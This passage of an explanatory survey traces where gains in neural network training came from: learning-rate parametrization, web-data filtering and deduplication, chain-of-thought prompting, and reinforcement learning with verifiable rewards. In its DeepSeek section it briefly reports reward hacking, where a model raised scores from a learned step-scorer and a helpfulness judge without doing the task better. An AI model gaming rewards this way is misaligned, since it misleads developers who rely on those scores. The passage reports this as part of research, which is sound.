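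The 2022 paper also argued that μP should be the only parametrization that allows settings to transfer across widths. *Scaling Exponents Across Parameterizations and Optimizers* (2024), by Everett and others, found that other parametrizations, including the standard one, also allow transfer if each layer's learning rate scales suitably with width. On this view, the learning rate still has to depend on the layer and the width, which was the practical core of μP, but the derivation no longer singles out one set of rules.

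Another objection is that this kind of analysis starts from how much a single step changes a layer's sums at the beginning of training, as *Hyperparameter Transfer Laws for Non-Recurrent Multi-Path Neural Networks* (2026) explains, but a large model takes hundreds of thousands of steps and its weights soon stop being random. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research finding that μP helps mainly early in training and that weight decay must be changed for the benefit to last. Kosson and others argued in 2025 that weight decay, more than μP, keeps updates comparable across widths for most of a run. The original theory did not cover weight decay, and the 2022 paper listed it among the settings that do not transfer.

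*Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) likewise notes that μP's assumptions do not hold in practice. For instance, they leave out warmup, and the transfer does not appear without it. To find out why μP works anyway, the study ran 16 ablations between μP and the standard approach. It traced the difference mainly to the embeddings, which learn much faster under μP. This partly supports the theory, since Yang and Hu's team had identified slow-learning embeddings as one of the standard approach's defects. But a developer might have got much of the benefit without the theory by trying a higher learning rate for the embeddings.

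Developers who have used μP mostly report good results. *Summer-22B* (2026), which describes a video model, found that the best learning rate carried over from 30 million to 1 billion parameters, though the developers also cut the rate for the middle layers to a tenth because that worked better. *LpWM* (2026) reports that transfer works "most of the time", but *Scaling laws for amplitude surrogates* (2026), a particle physics study, describes clear instability when learning rates were carried over to large networks. Scaling up can also involve more than width, and *On the Nonlinearity of Learning Rate Scaling for LLM Training* (2026) points out that μP does not directly cover training on more data. It argues that developers should transfer an effective learning rate that takes weight decay into account.

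So the theory led to a good rule, but its explanation of why the rule works is at best incomplete, much as with Adam. The theory still deserves more credit than the convergence proof, because its prediction that the best learning rate would stay the same as networks widened was specific and could easily have failed. The resulting rules also specified which settings developers should change and by how much.

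All of this theory deals with random weights and the size of updates. The variance rule depends on the number of inputs and the shape of the activation function, not on the task. Schoenholz and colleagues found that their depth limit did not visibly depend on the dataset, and μP uses the same rules for translation systems and image classifiers. Someone could apply every formula in this section without knowing what a network had learned.

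### Where these gains came from

The variance rules, the starting weights for the 10,000-layer network, and μP all came from theory, and none required mechanistic insight. Training statistics helped Glorot and Bengio find the problem behind the variance rules, and the correction for ReLU was derived with algebra after deep networks failed to train. Signal-propagation theory produced the starting weights for the 10,000-layer network, which mostly expanded what could be trained. With μP, developers still find the learning rate by trial and error on a small model, and later users have adjusted the rules the same way.

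## How was better training data chosen?

Researchers choose training data by running data ablations, in which they train identical small models on different versions of a dataset and keep the version whose models score highest. They rely on these experiments because no theory comparable to the rules for starting weights and learning rates predicts which web pages will make a better model. Those rules are the same for any training text, so developers cannot use them to choose it.

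Most open datasets start from Common Crawl, an archive of web pages collected since 2007. Besides useful text, it contains menus, advertisements, spam and many copies of the same pages. Developers extract the text, remove duplicates, filter out poor pages and often mix the rest with other sources. Some also have a language model write additional text.

### From web pages to text

In *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues at the company Hugging Face tested each data-processing step in turn. Their test models had 1.71 billion parameters, and those used to compare filters were trained on 28 billion tokens. For each version of the data, the team trained two models with different random samples and starting weights, then averaged their scores on eight benchmarks. They chose benchmarks on which repeat runs gave similar scores. They trained over 70 models, using about 80,000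 GPU hours on NVIDIA H100 chips.

Common Crawl supplies ready-made text files, but these keep a lot of menu text. Penedo's team got clearly better models by extracting the text from the original pages with a program called trafilatura. Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) found the same in *DataComp-LM* with models of 1.4 billion parameters. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect, models trained on the ready-made files scored 20.7, and those trained on trafilatura's text scored 24.5. Pages averaged 2,824 tokens in the ready-made files and 1,179 in trafilatura's version. In one example, the ready-made text of a newspaper's 1990 list of antiques markets includes login buttons and the names of all the newspaper's sections.

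### Deduplication

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021) reports that one 61-word passage about wedding designs appeared 61,036 times in C4, a standard web dataset, even though C4's creators had already tried to remove duplicates.

Lee's team used two methods. The first finds runs of 50 tokens that occur more than once and deletes the extra copies. The second, MinHash, finds pages that are nearly the same, such as flight advertisements that differ only in the names of cities. It breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words and defines the similarity of two pages as

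s = (runs that both pages contain) / (runs that at least one page contains)

Comparing every pair of pages would take too long. MinHash instead uses a hash function, which turns each run into an arbitrary number, and records the smallest number on each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s. Penedo's team used 112 hash functions in 14 groups of 8 and treated two pages as duplicates if all eight numbers in any group matched. The probability of that is

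1 − (1 − s⁸)¹⁴

which is 5% for s = 0.5, 77% for s = 0.75 and 98.8% for s = 0.85.

Lee and colleagues tested deduplication by training models with 1.5 billion parameters. After one pass over the original C4, 1.9% of the tokens a model produced without a prompt belonged to passages copied from the training data. With either kind of deduplication, the share was below 0.2%. Deduplication had a smaller effect on prediction, measured by perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better). Perplexity hardly changed on C4 pages without duplicates, and the first method lowered it by almost 3 points on Wikipedia text. Perplexity rose on pages that had copies in the original training data, as one would expect of models that had memorized less.

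*GPT-NeoX-20B* (2022) describes deduplication as already common practice for large models. It recommends deduplicating training data even when this improves neither loss nor benchmark scores, because it reduces leaks of that data. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirms that models trained on deduplicated text memorize less, but notes that no practical method finds every duplicate.

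Penedo's team expected that removing duplicates across the whole crawl would improve their models. They started with the newest of 96 snapshots of the web and worked back to the oldest, removing pages that resembled ones they had already kept. This cut about 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion but brought little improvement. To find out why, they trained one model on the 31 billion tokens left from a 2013 snapshot and another on text removed from that snapshot, and the second model was better. The pages they had kept contained more advertisements and lists of keywords. Good pages probably stay online for years and appear in many snapshots, so the procedure would have removed them from old snapshots and kept pages that soon disappeared.

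Deduplicating each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave much better models. Adding any of four milder methods for removing duplicates across snapshots made the results worse. Li's team found that MinHash would still remove 85% of the pages in their finished dataset, but saw no sign that these near-duplicates did harm.

Small training runs can't show how much deduplication is best. Penedo and colleagues imagine a dataset of 20 trillion tokens made up of 100 copies of the same pages. A random sample of a billion tokens would contain almost no repeated pages, but in a sample of a trillion tokens, each page would appear five times on average.

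### Rules and classifiers

C4's creators had deleted every line that did not end in a punctuation mark. When Penedo's team tested C4's rules one by one, this rule helped most but removed about 30% of all tokens. They adopted most of the other rules and looked for a substitute that removed fewer tokens. To find one, they used the good and bad versions of the same 2013 snapshot that their failed deduplication had given them. They calculated over 50 statistics for both, such as average line length, and set cut-offs where the two versions differed. Of the 16 filters this produced, they kept three, including one that deletes pages where at most 12% of lines end in punctuation. Together, the three removed about 22% of the tokens and raised the average score by about 1%. The finished dataset, FineWeb, has 15 trillion tokens.

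A quality classifier learns its rules from examples. The developer collects some text of the kind she wants and some ordinary web text, and trains a small program to tell them apart. In fastText, a classifier that Li's team used, each word and each pair of neighbouring words in effect gets a score, which is positive if it is more typical of the wanted text. The program averages the scores on a page and turns the average a into a probability:

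p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a))

A page with many phrases like "for example" might average 1.2, which gives p = 0.77, while a page full of "click here" might average −2, which gives p = 0.12. The developer then scores every page in the crawl and keeps those with the highest p.

For a subset called FineWeb-Edu, Penedo's team used Llama 3 to grade the educational value of 460,000 pages from 0 to 5. They trained a much smaller classifier to predict these grades and kept the pages it scored at least 3, which left 1.3 trillion tokens. In models trained on 350 billion tokens, this filtering raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

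### DataComp-LM

Developers often test new datasets with different architectures and settings, which makes their results hard to compare. Li and colleagues designed DataComp-LM as a contest with a fixed recipe. Participants select text from a pool of 240 trillion tokens, train a model at one of five scales with standard code, and test it on 53 tasks. The models have between 412 million and 6.9 billion parameters. The team ran 416 experiments of its own, including this comparison at 1.4 billion parameters, scored on the 22 tasks that vary least between runs:

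| Filter | Score |
|---|---|
| Rules and deduplication only | 27.5 |
| Number and importance of links to the page (PageRank) | 26.1 |
| Removing pages with similar meaning | 27.1 |
| Classifier using another network's activations | 27.2 |
| Asking a language model whether the page is useful | 28.6 |
| Perplexity under a small language model | 29.0 |
| Average of a small model's highest logits | 29.2 |
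| fastText classifier | 30.2 |

The winning filter uses only words and word pairs. Its results depended heavily on the examples of good text it was given. Li's team used popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply, along with a collection of mostly model-written instructions and answers. A model with 6.9 billion parameters trained on the pages selected this way scored 41.0, compared with 35.7 when the good examples came from Wikipedia. Keeping the top 10% of pages worked better than keeping 15% or 20%.

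Li and colleagues also tested whether people can recognize useful training text and found that human judgements of quality had limited value. Another of their experiments suggests the same, since adding reputable sources such as Wikipedia, books and scientific papers improved three less carefully filtered datasets but lowered the score of the team's own dataset from 31.1 to 29.9.

Li's team combined the finished dataset, DCLM-Baseline, with code and mathematics and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the mix. It reached 64% on MMLU, while Llama 3, with 8 billion parameters, reached 66% with 6.6 times as much compute. That ratio probably overstates the benefit of the data, because Meta trained Llama 3 on so much text that the last part of the run added little for the compute it used. A comparison with a fixed training recipe is more informative. A model trained on 140 billion tokens of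 DCLM-Baseline scored 44.1, while one trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9, so on this measure the better dataset more than halved the compute needed.

### Filter or repeat?

Strict filtering leaves less text, so a long training run has to repeat it. Suppose a developer can use FineWeb, with 15 trillion tokens, or FineWeb-Edu, with 1.3 trillion, and that each further pass over the same text is worth 10% less than the one before. Then k passes over U tokens are worth as much as

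U × (1 − 0.9ᵏ) / 0.1

fresh tokens. The last column below gives how much more valuable an average token of FineWeb-Edu must be for the developer to prefer it:

| Tokens in the training run | Worth with FineWeb | Worth with FineWeb-Edu | Advantage needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 1.3 trillion | any |
| 5.2 trillion | 5.2 trillion | 4.5 trillion | 1.2 times |
| 15 trillion | 15 trillion | 9.1 trillion | 1.6 times |
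| 60 trillion | 52 trillion | 12.9 trillion | 4.0 times |

No matter how many times the developer repeats FineWeb-Edu, it never helps more than 13 trillion fresh tokens would. A filter that performs best in a small test, where no data needs to be repeated, can therefore be too strict for the final run.

The 10% is only an assumption, and the real figure depends on the model and the data. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) reports that models with 146 million parameters, trained on only 100 million unique tokens, reached their lowest loss after 59 passes, so repetition can evidently help for many passes before it does harm.

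### Choosing the mixture

Developers used to set the proportions of different sources by judgement. OpenAI, for example, gave Wikipedia extra weight in GPT-3's training data because it seemed to be of high quality. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *RegMix*, used tiny experiments instead. They trained 512 models with a million parameters each on random mixtures of 17 sources from the Pile and recorded each model's loss L on held-out web pages. The simplest version of their method then fits

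L = ω₀ + ω₁x₁ + … + ω₁₇x₁₇

where xᵢ is the share of source i. A negative ωᵢ means that more text from that source lowers the loss. A version built from decision trees, which can also represent interactions between sources, made better predictions. It can evaluate a million untried mixtures in under ten seconds, and the team averaged the best 100.

Liu and colleagues tested the predictions on 64 models with a billion parameters, each trained on 25 times as much text as the tiny ones. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.97. The team's chosen mixture averaged 47.3 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 45.1 for proportions chosen by people. DoReMi, an earlier automated method, scored 46.8 and needed about ten times as much compute to find its mixture. But a model trained only on the Pile's web pages also scored 46.8, so that simple change gave most of the gain over the human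 choice. Loss on ordinary web pages was a better guide to benchmark scores than loss on Wikipedia, which the team had expected to be the best.

### Synthetic text

A language model can rewrite a badly formatted page as an encyclopedia article or as questions and answers, so that training on the result repeats the same facts in new words rather than in an identical copy. NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC includes text of this kind. Li and colleagues list it among the newer datasets that build on their work.

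Developers can also use synthetic text to target particular skills. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in 2025, has nearly the same architecture as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. Its training data includes a lot of synthetic mathematics and code. But Alibaba also trained Qwen3 on much more text, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the synthetic data. The 2026 experiment that found larger gains from better data than from better recipes did not test synthetic text.

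### How far can developers trust small tests?

All these methods assume that the best dataset for a small model is also the best for a large one. Li's team checked this with ten ways of selecting data. Scores at 412 million parameters had a correlation of 0.84 with scores at 6.9 billion, and the correlation rose to 0.98 for scores at 2.8 billion.

*Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* (2025) casts doubt on small tests. It compared variants of the DataComp-LM data on a model the size of the smallest GPT-2 and found that a slight change in the learning rate could change which variant looked better. Developers usually test every dataset with the same learning rate but tune the rate for the final run, so a small test may favour whichever dataset suits its learning rate. These results are compatible with Li's if small tests can tell good datasets from bad ones but often misrank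 datasets of similar quality. In that case, the tests will become less useful as the remaining differences between datasets shrink.

The choice of benchmarks also influences which text is kept. FineWeb-Edu improved exam scores, but models trained on it were worse at predicting many other kinds of text, which exam scores alone would not have shown. Penedo and colleagues report that perplexity rose from 23.8 to 29.9 on Reddit posts and from 247 to 575 on tweets in African American English. It fell from 12.7 to 9.9 on Wikipedia's pages about mathematics and logic.

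Selection also cannot continue indefinitely, because the crawl is finite. Li's team kept 3.8 trillion of their 240 trillion tokens, less than 2%, and most of the pages they kept have near-duplicates, so even a single pass over them repeats a lot of text. UltraFineWeb, a 2025 dataset, uses a filter trained to predict which text will improve a model's results. Such a filter may find better pages in the crawl, but it can't add new ones, so further gains will have to come increasingly from new sources or synthetic text.

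### Does reading the text count as insight?

Penedo's team looked at the pages they had kept and saw that many were junk. This was insight into data rather than weights. Anyone can read the training text before a network exists, and knowing that a page is an advertisement doesn't show what any weight computes. None of these studies used insight into weights, which would have meant, for example, tracing a model's mistakes in long division to particular weights and learning from them which worked examples to add.

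Several filters used trained networks. The classifier for FineWeb-Edu takes another network's activations as input, and two of the methods in Li's comparison use a language model's predictions to score pages. But the researchers could use the resulting scores without knowing how the networks produced them.

A language model can do much of the reading needed to choose data, as Llama 3 did for FineWeb-Edu, so progress may not be slowed by how much text people can read and understand. Informed opinions about the text were also not very reliable. Researchers expected too much of Wikipedia and of deduplication across snapshots, and discovered their mistakes only by training models. Reading the text helped Penedo's team understand a failure they had already seen in the scores.

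### Where these gains came from

Better text extraction, deduplication within snapshots, rule-based filters, quality classifiers and tuned mixtures all came from trial and error. Ideas about what good text looks like guided many of the trials, and regression reduced the number of mixtures to test. The mathematics behind MinHash helps find similar pages but does not predict whether removing them will help. Developers also adopted deduplication partly to reduce memorization. Synthetic text began with ideas about useful content, and developers judge it by the scores of the models trained on it. None of these gains depended on training statistics or mechanistic insight. The experiments required only text, a fixed recipe and a score, so AI agents might be able to run them too.

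## How did language models come to reason at length?

Two large gains came from getting trained models to write out their reasoning before answering. In 2022, researchers found that models solve many more problems when prompted to do this. From 2024, developers used reinforcement learning to train models to do it without being prompted, and the written reasoning grew to thousands of tokens.

### Prompts that make a model show its working

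GPT-3 often failed at multi-step arithmetic problems, even when the prompt (the text a user gives the model to continue) included solved examples. After its release in 2020, users noticed that it did better when they got it to work in stages. In 2021, Reynolds and McDonell tried the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps" on a simple problem but did not measure how much it helped. Nye and others trained models to write intermediate results on a "scratchpad" before answering.

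Wei and others (2022) got similar behaviour without any training. Their prompts contained a few example questions, each followed by the reasoning that leads to the answer, and the model imitated the pattern. They called this reasoning a chain of thought. Prompting this way raised the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school word problems, from 17.9% to 56.9%.

Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, left out the worked examples. They added "Let's think step by step" after the question, let the model write, and then gave it the question and its own text again, followed by "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is". This raised the score of a model from OpenAI's GPT-3 family from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, an easier set of word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Eight worked examples produced higher scores,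 93.0% and 48.7%, but people had to write them for each kind of task. When the examples came from a set of commonsense questions instead, the model scored only 27.0% on MultiArith.

The team compared 16 phrasings on MultiArith, seven of them misleading or irrelevant on purpose. These are most of them:

| Text added after the question | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7% |
| First, | 77.3% |
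| Let's think about this logically. | 74.5% |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2% |
| Let's think like a detective step by step. | 70.3% |
| Let's think | 57.5% |
| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7% |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8% |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7% |
| (nothing) | 17.7% |
| By the way, I found a good restaurant nearby. | 17.5% |
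| Abrakadabra! | 15.5% |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3% |

Every phrasing that encouraged reasoning helped, but by very different amounts. "Let's think step by step" scored highest. "Let's think" scored 21 points lower, while the single word "First," did nearly as well as the full phrase, and no theory predicted either result. The method did not help small models, and on one set of commonsense questions accuracy fell from 68.8% to 64.6%.

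Kojima and colleagues left open how to find better phrasings automatically. Other researchers soon had language models propose phrasings and kept the ones that scored best on sample questions. The program search that produced Lion worked in much the same way.

### Why writing out the steps helps

A later explanation is based on the transformer's architecture, which puts each token through a fixed number of layers. This limits how many operations the model can carry out one after another before it writes the first token of its answer. But every token it writes becomes part of the input for the next one. If it writes 50 tokens of working before it answers, the chain of consecutive operations can be about 50 times as long as if it answered at once. For example, to work out how many pens remain when a shop has 3 boxes of 12 and sells 7, the model can write down 36 and then only has to subtract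 7 from a number already in its input.

Anyone can make this argument from the network's design without knowing its weights. It explains why writing out intermediate steps can help, but not why a model writes good steps when asked, which presumably has a lot to do with the worked solutions in its training text. It also can't be used to predict which of two phrasings of the request will work better.

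Prompts of this kind matter less for models that developers have trained to reason, since these models write out their working anyway. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reports that worked examples in the prompt consistently made the model perform worse, and recommends that users just describe the problem and the format they want.

### How reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards works

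OpenAI released the first of these reasoning models, o1, in September 2024 but kept the details of its training to itself. DeepSeek published its own method four months later. The method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks whether the model's answer is correct. Training repeats four steps:

1. Take a question with a known answer, such as a problem from a mathematics competition.
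2. Let the model write several answers. They differ because it picks each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities it has computed.
3. Have a program compare each final answer with the correct one and give a reward of 1 or 0.
4. Take a gradient step that makes the tokens of the better-rewarded answers more likely and the tokens of the others less likely.

DeepSeek's algorithm for the last step, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), judges each answer against the others in its group. The advantage of answer i, with reward rᵢ, is

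Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Suppose the model writes eight answers and two are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct answer gets an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. If only one of the eight is correct, its advantage is 2.65, so rarer successes have more influence. If all eight are correct, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question, so the useful questions are those it gets right only some of the time.

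The advantage applies to every token of an answer, including any false starts on the way to a correct result. No person or program grades the individual steps.

GRPO also limits how far the model can move. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The algorithm maximizes the average of

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2 and a positive advantage, a token that has become 20% more likely gets no further push. A small penalty also discourages the model from drifting away from an earlier copy of itself.

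An older algorithm, PPO, predicts the expected reward with a second network, usually about as large as the model. GRPO does without this network, which saves memory and computing time. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when one of PPO's settings had its usual value, and nearly as well once DeepSeek tuned that setting. As with AdamW, part of the new method's lead came from comparing it with a poorly tuned alternative, although not having to do that tuning is also an advantage.

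### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

DeepSeek applied RLVR directly to DeepSeek-V3-Base, without first giving it examples of reasoning to imitate. The base model is a pretrained mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of which are used for each token. DeepSeek used a short template to tell the model to think first and then answer, with a pair of tags around each part. Half the reward was for a correct answer and half for using the tags. The run lasted 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. The run cost about $202,000 at a rental price of $2 per GPU hour, not counting the base model.

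The result was DeepSeek-R1-Zero. On the 2024 AIME, a competition for American high-school students, its accuracy rose during training from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor's score, and majority voting among several answers raised it to 86.7%. Its answers grew steadily longer, and words like "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common as at the start. "Wait" was rare at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

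*DeepSeek-R1* attributes the longer answers to the model's own adaptation rather than to outside changes. That is mostly fair, but at training step 8,200 the team doubled the maximum answer length to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped.

DeepSeek's researchers designed the reward and template and chose the questions, length limit and base model, but they did not write the reasoning steps or reward particular ones. The model may have learned its way of reasoning from its pretraining text, which included a lot of mathematics and code with the reasoning written out, as well as web pages containing many answers generated by OpenAI's models. To check whether such pages were necessary, the team applied the same kind of training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before o1 existed. The trained model scored 22.3% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own instruction-tuned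 version. So RLVR can work without any text from reasoning models, though the base model's training data surely included worked solutions by people.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek did shape the reasoning of the model it released as DeepSeek-R1. It first trained the model on thousands of examples that people and another model had rewritten in a conversational first person, and later added a reward for keeping to one language, which slightly reduced performance. Training on the rewritten examples alone gave an AIME score of only 59.0%, which the team attributes to the small number of examples. A first round of reinforcement learning raised the score to 74.0%, and further training raised it to 79.8%. The team warns that the lively style of R1's reasoning mainly reflects these choices and is not a sign of human-like intelligence.

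### What DeepSeek tried and dropped

Several more elaborate ideas did not work. One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning as well as the result. The team found it hard to define a step and harder to judge whether one was correct. The model being trained also learned to exploit the scorer's mistakes, raising its score without doing the task better, which is called reward hacking. Reward hacking also occurred with a learned judge of helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests.

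Another idea was Monte Carlo tree search, which DeepMind's Go programs had used to explore possible moves. A text can continue in vastly more ways than a Go game, so DeepSeek limited the search, but this left the model stuck with mediocre solutions. The network meant to judge half-finished answers was also hard to train. In DeepSeek's experiments, the simpler method of checking only the final answer did better than either idea, though there were good arguments for both.

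Even that method failed at first. On a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model, longer answers became repetitive and AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. The gains appeared only in models with at least 32 billion parameters. RLVR is therefore another method whose gains can be missed in tests on small models. The later success with Qwen2-Math-7B suggests that a base model's training data matters as well as its size.

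### Does the training add new abilities?

RLVR could raise scores by teaching a model to solve new problems, or by making it more reliable on problems it could already solve sometimes. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these two explanations in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

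If a base model solves each of two problems in 2% of its attempts, its pass@1 is 2% and its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or about 99%. If training then raises its success rate to 90% on the first problem but lowers it to zero on the second, its pass@1 rises to 45% and its pass@256 falls to 50%.

Yue's team saw this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did much better with a single attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version at k = 128. During one training run, pass@1 on the training questions rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 declined.

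A model given 256 attempts may reach the right number by chance, so the team read the reasoning on problems that the models rarely solved. On GSM8K, the base model had found the answer to 25 such problems, and for 24 of them at least one chain of thought was sound. The results were similar in programming, which is an even better check because a lucky guess almost never passes a full set of tests.

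The choice of reinforcement learning algorithm made little difference. Six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, left almost the same gap, 42.6 to 43.9 points, between the trained model's pass@1 and the base model's pass@256. By contrast, distillation, which trains a model on answers written by a stronger one, raised pass@k above the base model's at every k. DeepSeek's results also favour distillation for smaller models. A 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6% on the AIME after training on R1's answers, compared with 47.0% after a long run of reinforcement learning.

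RLVR is still useful, because someone who asks a question once benefits fully from a higher pass@1 and usually can't pick the one correct answer out of 256. But in these experiments, RLVR mostly brought out abilities that pretraining had already produced.

This is less certain for larger runs. The comparison of algorithms used only 2,000 training questions. Sampling 32 answers per question instead of 8 narrowed the gap a little, and Yue and colleagues left open whether much more training would close it. They suggested that better exploration and tasks with many turns might overcome the limit. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training on a planned sequence of questions, called a curriculum, can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model.

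### Why did random rewards work?

Shao and others (2025) improved the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, another of Alibaba's models, by training it with rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a synthesis of research on unreliable rewards, reports that random rewards raised accuracy by 21.4 points on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Most of the gain disappeared on the newer 2025 AIME, and Llama and OLMo-2 models gained little or got worse.

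Training with random rewards can improve Qwen2.5-Math's performance on math problems. One explanation is that clipping strengthens whatever the model already tends to do, and Qwen2.5-Math tends to reason in the style of computer code, which suits these problems. Without clipping, random rewards should have no net effect, because over many rounds they make each kind of answer more likely about as often as less likely.

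Another explanation is that the model's training data included the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, the model could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, while a Llama model of similar size could do so for only 3.8%. On a benchmark without such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. Other researchers reply that the effect of clipping is too small to matter and that the gains depend on how strong the model was to begin with, since some models outside the Qwen family also improve. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open, partly because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

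*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), one of the replies, describes training on questions that do not appear among the listed sources of Qwen2.5-Math's training data, and argues that random rewards mainly change the model's entropy (how varied its outputs are). This makes the model's familiarity with the training questions an unlikely cause, but its familiarity with the test questions remains a possibility. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines that possibility by analyzing what changes inside the network. It hypothesizes that such training switches the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

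*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the questions random as well as the rewards. A version of OLMo-2 received strings of random tokens as problems and coin tosses as rewards. When an instruction to solve the maths problem and show the reasoning preceded the random tokens, the model's accuracy on real held-out questions rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed the same pattern.

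Memorized test answers probably don't explain all of that, though they may explain much of what happened on MATH-500. On easier benchmarks, RLVR probably works partly by getting a model to use a skill it already has, and even an uninformative reward can sometimes do this.

The episode also shows a weakness of trial and error. A developer who tested random rewards only on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500 would have seen a large improvement and kept using them. Researchers could find the problem by running the same test on other models and a newer benchmark, without needing to look inside the network.

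### How large is the gain, and can developers predict it?

Anson Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of the gain in August 2025, in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They found that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that does not reason at length, would have needed roughly ten times as much pretraining compute to match o1's scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and on two sets of mathematics problems. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, "at least on some benchmarks".

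The qualification matters because written reasoning helps most on mathematics and science questions, and because nobody outside OpenAI knows what else changed between the two models. The estimate also counts only training compute, while a reasoning model uses far more compute for each answer. On problems from 2024 mathematics contests, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote an average of 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Spending more tokens on separate attempts did not make up the difference. On the 2024 AIME, majority voting over 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, which fits the idea that the gain comes from a longer chain of steps. Even with these reservations, the estimated factor of ten is larger than the combined effect of the published changes to the transformer recipe in the small-scale tests.

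Developers would like to know before a long run how much it will bring. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), by Khatri and others, describes the practice as "more art than science" and proposes an S-shaped curve for the average reward R on held-out questions after training compute C:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R₀ is the reward before training, A is the ceiling, C_mid is the compute that achieves half the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. For example, with a starting reward of 0.21, a ceiling of 0.61 and B = 1, the reward is 0.41 at C_mid, 0.51 at three times that compute and 0.57 at nine times. A developer can fit the curve to the early part of a run and estimate where the reward will level off.

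Khatri and others spent over 400,000 GPU hours comparing recipes in this way. Their final recipe, ScaleRL, combines methods that other groups had already published. Its fitted ceiling of 0.61 was higher than that of any other recipe they tested, including DeepSeek's, and a run of 100,000 GPU hours ended close to the predicted curve. Yue's team had found hardly any difference between algorithms, but their runs were much smaller, and differences in the ceiling may not show at that scale.

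*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) is more cautious about prediction. Most developers run out of compute long before the curve levels off, so a simpler formula, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount, fits about as well. Both formulas matched the data they were fitted to almost perfectly. They predicted mathematics scores well for up to twice the compute covered by that data, a short range compared with the scaling laws for pretraining, which hold over many orders of magnitude. Their predictions for programming and planning were less accurate.

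### Where these gains came from

Researchers developed chain-of-thought prompting by trial and error. They probably tried it because people make fewer mistakes when they write down the steps, and the theory explaining it in terms of serial computation came afterwards. They chose the exact phrasings by how well they scored, first by hand and then automatically.

RLVR draws more on theory, because GRPO and PPO build on a mathematical method for learning from rewards that dates from 1992, and DeepSeek designed GRPO partly to save memory. DeepSeek settled most of the rest by trial and error, including the reward, the clipping limit and the size of the base model, and dropped two well-argued ideas when they did not work. ScaleRL also came from trial and error, with fitted curves to shorten the trials.

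None of these gains depended on training statistics or mechanistic insight. DeepSeek's researchers read R1-Zero's reasoning and noticed that it mixed languages, but this reasoning is text the model writes, and it doesn't establish what the model's weights compute. The one study here that examined networks' internals was an attempt to explain the effect of random rewards after others had found it. RLVR needs only questions and a way to score the answers, so developers can also use it to train models that propose experiments.

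## What did engineering for the hardware contribute?

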